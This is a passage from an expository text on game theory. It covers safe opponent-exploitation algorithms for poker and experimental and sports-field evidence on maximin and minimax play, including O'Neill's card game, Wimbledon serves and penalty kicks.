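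The shortfall is also a problem for Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, which need at least one exact maximin strategy. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, replace the value in the calculation with what the program's starting strategy guarantees. The program counts anything above that level as a gift, and its expected total cannot fall below what the starting strategy guaranteed. They found that the adapted algorithms performed well in simplified forms of poker. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also measures safety against the strategy a program already has, instead of an exact equilibrium.

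Hidden cards make gifts harder to count. In the simplified poker game from the previous section, the row player's optimal plan loses an average of 5/6. Suppose the column player drops a high card, which they should never do. If the row player sees the card afterwards, they know that the column player would have earned 0 with it instead of 5/3. Even if the column player plays low cards perfectly, the average loss is now 0, so the row player can count a gift of 5/6. If the card stays hidden, it might have been a low one, which the column player can correctly drop, so the row player cannot safely count a gift. Jeary and Turrini's algorithm assumes that players see the cards after each hand, and it counts the smallest gift consistent with what the opponent did.

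The row player can still learn about an opponent whose cards stay hidden. A column player who follows the optimal plan in that game drops a third of the low cards and no high ones, or one hand in six. If an opponent drops half of several hundred hands, the row player can be almost sure that the opponent is not following that plan, although no single hand proves it. Working out the opponent's actual strategy from such evidence is difficult. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods can fail to find the true strategy in games with hidden information, and gives a method that converges to it when the opponent's strategy is fixed.

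A program may also have to change how it plays to learn about its opponent, for example by calling more often to see the opponent's cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) limits the losses this can cause. It starts from a strategy with a known guarantee and allows only strategies whose guarantee is at most ρ lower, even when the program is playing purely to gather information. If the model is wrong, the program may exploit less than it could have, but the lower guarantee still holds. That guarantee applies to each hand separately, so with ρ = 0.01 a program could in the worst case lose an extra 10 over 1,000 hands. A program that risks only the gifts it has received avoids this loss, but has to wait for gifts it can verify.

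Much of the recent testing uses small games, where a computer can find the exact best reply to any strategy. *StratFormer* (2026) tests a learned model of opponents on Leduc hold 'em, which has six cards and 936 situations that a player can tell apart. The program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) counts how often the opponent takes each action, computes a restricted response to that pattern, and then calculates the most this response could lose to any opponent in the full game. It accepts a larger possible loss only as the evidence about the opponent grows. This calculation holds even if the model of the opponent is wrong, but it requires a game small enough to solve completely, and full-scale poker is too large.

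Opponents may also change their strategy during a match, which *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) addresses with a limited budget for adapting. An opponent may even set a trap by making a mistake on purpose and stopping once the other player starts to exploit it. Saving gifts protects against this. If the column player in the five-row matrix chooses column 3 for two rounds and then switches to column 1, a row player who spends the allowance as soon as possible earns 5, 6.875 and 0.125, for a total of 12. This is exactly three times the value, so the column player gains nothing from the trap.

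## What people choose in experiments and professional sport

Economists have tested the maximin rule and the minimax theorem as descriptions of how people behave. If people follow the rule, they should pick the row with the highest minimum when they face an unfamiliar matrix. If they follow the theorem, two people who play a zero-sum game repeatedly should mix their actions in the minimax proportions and in no predictable order.

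### Choosing a row in an unfamiliar matrix

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, gave 72 students at the University of Arizona 18 small games. The students had not studied game theory, and they saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from one game to the next. Payoffs ran from 12 to 98 points. Each student drew one game at random and received 40 cents for every point earned in it. For 45 students, the computer hid the payoffs in boxes that they had to open one at a time, which left a record of what each student looked at. The other 27 saw all the payoffs throughout.

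One of the games gave the student these payoffs.

| | Partner's first action | Partner's second action | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 27 | 27 | 45.5 |
| B | 43 | 68 | 43 | 55.5 |
| C | 39 | 87 | 39 | 63 |

The maximin rule selects B, and the rule that treats the partner's actions as equally likely selects C. But the partner's first action gave the partner a higher payoff than the second whatever the student did, so a student who noticed this would expect the first action and choose A. Half the students played this game and the other half played a near copy of it. Across the two versions, 42 of the 72 students chose A or its equivalent, although it had the lowest minimum of the three actions. At most 30 students (42%) therefore made the maximin choice.

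Costa-Gomes and colleagues used all 18 games to estimate how common each of nine rules was, assuming that each student followed one rule throughout, with occasional errors. Their "pessimistic" type follows the maximin rule for single actions.

| Rule | 45 students with hidden payoffs, from choices | 27 students with visible payoffs, from choices | The same 45, from choices and look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
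| Maximin | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Highest average payoff | 24.0% | 19.9% | 44.8% |
| Best response to a partner who picks the highest average | 49.6% | 34.4% | 44.1% |
| Highest average after deleting the partner's dominated actions | 17.5% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Equilibrium | 4.4% | 16.0% | 0% |
| All others | 4.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

The 4.5% in the last column represents two students, and the evidence that they followed the maximin rule is weak. In just over half of their games they did not look up all the payoffs the rule needs, and even in the other games the model treats 60% of their choices as random. Costa-Gomes and colleagues put very little confidence in that estimate. They also report that Haruvy, Stahl and Wilson looked for pessimistic players in a 1999 experiment and found none, but did find a few optimists, who choose the row with the highest maximum.

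Maximin would also have paid badly. Given what the other students chose, a student who followed it in all 18 games would have earned 16% less than one who always chose the best response to a partner picking the option with the highest average payoff. A student who always picked the highest average would have earned 14% less than that best responder. So most of the loss from maximin came from ignoring the partner's payoffs, and pessimism added little.

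The zeros are weaker evidence about caution than they appear. Maximin and the highest average select the same action in 15 of the 18 games each student faced, so only three games could distinguish a cautious student from one who averages. Students also had little reason to fear the worst column, because the lowest payoff in any game was worth $4.80 and they risked only part of a small prize. We can therefore learn little from the results about how people choose when one entry is disastrous.

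### Unprofitable games

Maximin has a better chance of describing what people do in unprofitable games, where equilibrium gives a player no more than the security level and theorists such as Aumann doubted that players would use their equilibrium strategies. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had people play two such games, which differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. As the theorists had suspected, people did not reliably play equilibrium, but neither rule accounted for more than 53% of the choices in either game, and longer play did not settle which rule described them better. Which rule did better depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was. This would be expected if people weigh risk against possible gain, since a player who strictly follows either rule ignores that risk.

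Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, removed the doubt about the opponent by having subjects play against a computer that always used its equilibrium mix. One of the two games was zero-sum, and the other was an unprofitable game whose maximin strategy was a single action. Only a minority of subjects played in line with equilibrium in either game, and in the unprofitable game more of them played in line with the maximin strategy.

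This is the clearest case of maximin play in these experiments, but it can be explained without worst-case reasoning. The maximin action pays at least the security level, v, in every column. Because the game is unprofitable, no strategy can average more than v against the computer's mix, so the maximin action must pay exactly v in every column the computer uses. It gives the same average as the alternatives, with no variation. Someone who dislikes gambling with money would choose it even if they were sure of the computer's probabilities.

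### O'Neill's card game

A single choice doesn't show the probabilities a player is using, so a test of the minimax theorem needs the same people to play the same game many times. Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment became the standard test. Each of two players picks an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The row player wins if both pick the joker or if they pick different number cards, and the column player wins otherwise. The optimal mix for both is to play the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. Against that mix, the row player wins 40% of the time with any card, because a joker beats the opponent's joker and a number card beats the two other number cards. Players can only win or lose, so their attitudes to risk do not affect the solution.

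O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got a nickel. The averages were close to the theorem's prediction, with row players choosing the joker 36% of the time and column players 43%. Individual players were often much further from it, with rates from 16% to 72%. If everyone had used the optimal mix, about 19 players in 20 would have fallen between 30% and 50%, but 14 of the 50 fell outside that range.

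Proportions are only part of what the theorem requires, and two further predictions need separate tests.

If the opponent uses the optimal mix, every action in a player's own mix should win equally often, so unequal win rates are a sign that the opponent's mix is not optimal. In O'Neill's first pair, the row player chose the joker only 18% of the time. The column player won 89% of the rounds when playing the joker and 46% of the others, but played it only 35% of the time.

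Each choice should be a random draw that does not depend on earlier ones. A player who keeps repeating two jokers and then three number cards has the right proportions but is predictable.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data and found less support for the theorem than he had. The players' choices depended strongly on their own earlier choices, and in several cases on their opponent's, and they did not move closer to the optimal mix with experience. Brown and Rosenthal took this dependence to mean that the players did not believe their opponents were using the optimal mix. On that reading, the players were in the position Ellsberg described, trying to outguess someone they thought could be outguessed.

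Difficulty in producing random sequences cannot be the whole reason people depart from the optimal mix. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, had people play O'Neill's game with a procedure that asked them for their mixes directly, and their choices still did not match the optimal mix. In the zero-sum game that Shachat and colleagues ran against the computer, more people played in line with giving all their actions equal probability than with equilibrium. That experiment is a weak test of the theorem, however, because a computer that never leaves its equilibrium mix makes every action in the player's equilibrium mix equally good, so players lose nothing on average by choosing those actions in the wrong proportions.

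### Serving at tennis

An hour in a laboratory may be too short to learn to be unpredictable, so Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), studied professional tennis players, who had years of practice at it. A serve almost always goes to one side of the service court or the other, and the receiver has to lean one way before knowing which. Walker and Wooders model each point as a matrix of the server's chances of winning it, with made-up numbers that resemble the data.

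| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

There is no saddle point. The server should serve left 53% of the time, the receiver should expect left two-thirds of the time, and the server then wins 65% of the points.

In a real match nobody can observe these numbers or which way the receiver leans, so nobody can calculate the optimal mix and compare it with the serves. An observer can see the direction of each first serve and who won the point. Walker and Wooders collected this from videotapes of ten matches between leading men, played between 1974 and 1997. The chances of winning a point differ between servers and between the two sides of the court, so each match contains four separate games, giving 40 games with 3,026 first serves in total. For comparison, they ran the same tests on O'Neill's 50 players. The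 p-value in the table is the probability of seeing data at least this far from the theorem's predictions if those predictions are correct.

| | Tennis, 40 games | O'Neill, 50 players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal win rates rejected at the 5% level | 1 (2 expected by chance) | 10 (2.5 expected) |
| p-value for all of them together | 0.85 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Independence rejected at the 5% level | 5 (2 expected) | 15 (2.5 expected) |
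| p-value for all of them together | 0.001 | 0.000007 |

Servers won 64% of the points when they served left and 65% when they served right. Walker and Wooders also calculated how likely their test was to detect mistakes by receivers. If receivers in the matrix above expected left half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, servers would win 68.5% of the points when serving left and 61% when serving right, and the test would detect this with a probability of 0.58. If receivers expected left only 40% of the time, the probability would be 0.98. So the data rule out large errors by most receivers, but the test could have missed moderate ones.

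Comparing win rates also tests only the receiver's behavior, because the server's win rates are equal whenever the receiver divides attention correctly, whatever proportions the server uses. A server who went left 80% of the time would pass the test against a receiver who divided attention correctly and never adjusted. The choice of matches is another weakness. Walker and Wooders wanted long matches to get enough points, and they acknowledge that a match may be long partly because both men are playing as the theorem predicts.

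Even these players did not choose each serve independently, because they changed direction too often. In the 1987 Australian final, Stefan Edberg hit 47 first serves to the left and 22 to the right from one side of the court. He changed direction 39 times, when the same serves in random order would have averaged about 30 changes. Walker and Wooders connect this with many psychological experiments in which people who try to produce random sequences switch too much. O'Neill's players were further from random. One of them switched between the joker and the number cards 78 times out of 104, so an opponent who expected a switch every time would have been right three times in four.

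Walker and Wooders think that tennis players may recognise the right mix only subconsciously, and that a good opponent soon punishes any large departure from it. The same reasoning would explain why servers still switch sides too often. A receiver can notice during a match that serves to one side are winning more points, but has to keep track of the order of the serves to profit from a slight tendency to switch.

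### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is close to a matrix game, since the kicker picks a side and the goalkeeper usually has to dive before seeing where the ball is going. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's 2003 study covered 1,417 penalties and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each over five years. For each kicker, he tested whether kicks to the two sides had the same chance of scoring, counting kicks to the centre as kicks to the kicker's natural side. The test rejected equality at the 5% level for 2 of the 22 kickers, when chance alone would produce about one rejection.

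That agrees with the theorem, but with so few kicks per player, any other result would have been surprising. A kicker who scored with 90% of his kicks to one side and 70% to the other would usually pass the test after 30 kicks. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) also point out in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that a kicker meets a different goalkeeper at almost every penalty. The optimal mix may change with the pairing of kicker and goalkeeper, so pooling a kicker's penalties combines several games.

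Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose had run into the same difficulty in 2002 with 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. They tested predictions that hold even when different kickers and goalkeepers are pooled, for example that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, and the data matched them. Their evidence on individual kickers was weaker. Of the 27 who had taken at least five penalties, 5 failed the test of equal scoring at the 10% level, compared with about 2.7 expected by chance.

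### Taking the skill into the laboratory

Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers played abstract matrix games in a laboratory as the minimax theorem predicts. Students in such experiments do not, so the result suggested that any skill at mixing footballers learn on the field carries over to other games.

Two replies followed in 2010. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley ran laboratory experiments with professionals, including world-class poker players, and could not reproduce the result. The title of their 2009 working paper, *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, gives their conclusion. Wooders reanalysed the original data and argued that the footballers' choices were inconsistent with equilibrium. If he is right, there was no result to reproduce. A related 2011 experiment gave expert chess players a laboratory game that requires reasoning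 backwards from the end, as they are used to doing, and they played much as students do.

These doubts do not extend to the field evidence. Wooders is one of the economists who found that tennis players equalise win rates, and both findings can be true. Tennis players get constant feedback about which serves win, against opponents who are trying to exploit them, in a game they have played since childhood. A professional given a matrix on a sheet of paper has none of these advantages and only a short session to learn the game.

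### Half a million serves

By 2023 researchers had much better data. Gauriot and colleagues used records of 3,172 professional matches played between 2005 and 2009, collected by Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball at major tournaments. After they removed every game with an inconsistent score, 465,262 serves remained, including second serves and serves by women.

A single game of the kind Walker and Wooders studied, with one server and one side of the court, often had only 10 to 30 serves. Their test becomes unreliable when thousands of such small samples are combined, and it can reject equal win rates even when they are truly equal. Gauriot and colleagues replaced it with an exact test. With so few serves, the exact test has only a limited number of possible results, so they added a random draw that makes it reject a true theory exactly 5% of the time. Because the outcome depends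 partly on the draw, they ran the test 10,000 times on the same data.

| | Serves | Runs that rejected equal win rates at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Men, first serves | 226,298 | 0.01% |
| Men, second serves | 86,702 | 2.58% |
| Women, first serves | 110,886 | 44.73% |
| Women, second serves | 41,376 | 16.01% |

Men's serves are consistent with the theorem under a far harder test than earlier ones. For women's first serves, the test is about as likely to reject equal win rates as not, but the departures are still small. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, women won 57.9% of the points after serving left and 56.6% after serving right, compared with 65.0% and 64.7% for men. When Gauriot and colleagues applied the new test to O'Neill's 5,250 choices, every run rejected equal win rates, even though the data on women's first serves contained about 20 times as many choices.

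The larger sample also changes how to read earlier studies that found no departure. In 2007, Hsu, Huang and Tang concluded from nine women's matches and eight juniors' matches that women and juniors equalise win rates. On the same data, the new test rejected equality in 18.1% of runs for the women and 49.2% for the juniors.

The receiver's ranking explains much of the result for women. Since the receiver's choices determine whether the server's win rates are equal, Gauriot and colleagues divided the matches by the receiver's ranking. For women, the test clearly rejected equal win rates when the receiver was in the bottom half, but did not come close to rejecting them when she was in the top half. For men, it did not reject equality in either half. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that the serve matters more in men's tennis, so a man who receives badly is hurt more by it and has more reason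 to learn, or less chance of staying on the tour. Men's first serves average 160 km/h and women's 135 km/h, and the server wins 64% of points in men's matches and 58% in women's. These figures are consistent with the explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately, and men's and women's tennis differ in other ways.

In those years tournaments used Hawk-Eye mainly on their principal courts, where the best players appear most often, so even the lower-ranked players in the data are strong professionals. The data still don't record the receiver's guess, so nobody can check whether the server is indifferent because the receiver mixes correctly, or whether the receiver is indifferent too.

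The larger sample confirms the earlier finding on independence. *Nash at Wimbledon* (2016), an earlier version of the study, rejects independence for both men and women, on first and second serves, in each case because players change direction too often. Women do so more than men. Higher-ranked men hit their first serves in a more random order than lower-ranked men, while ranking made no significant difference among women.
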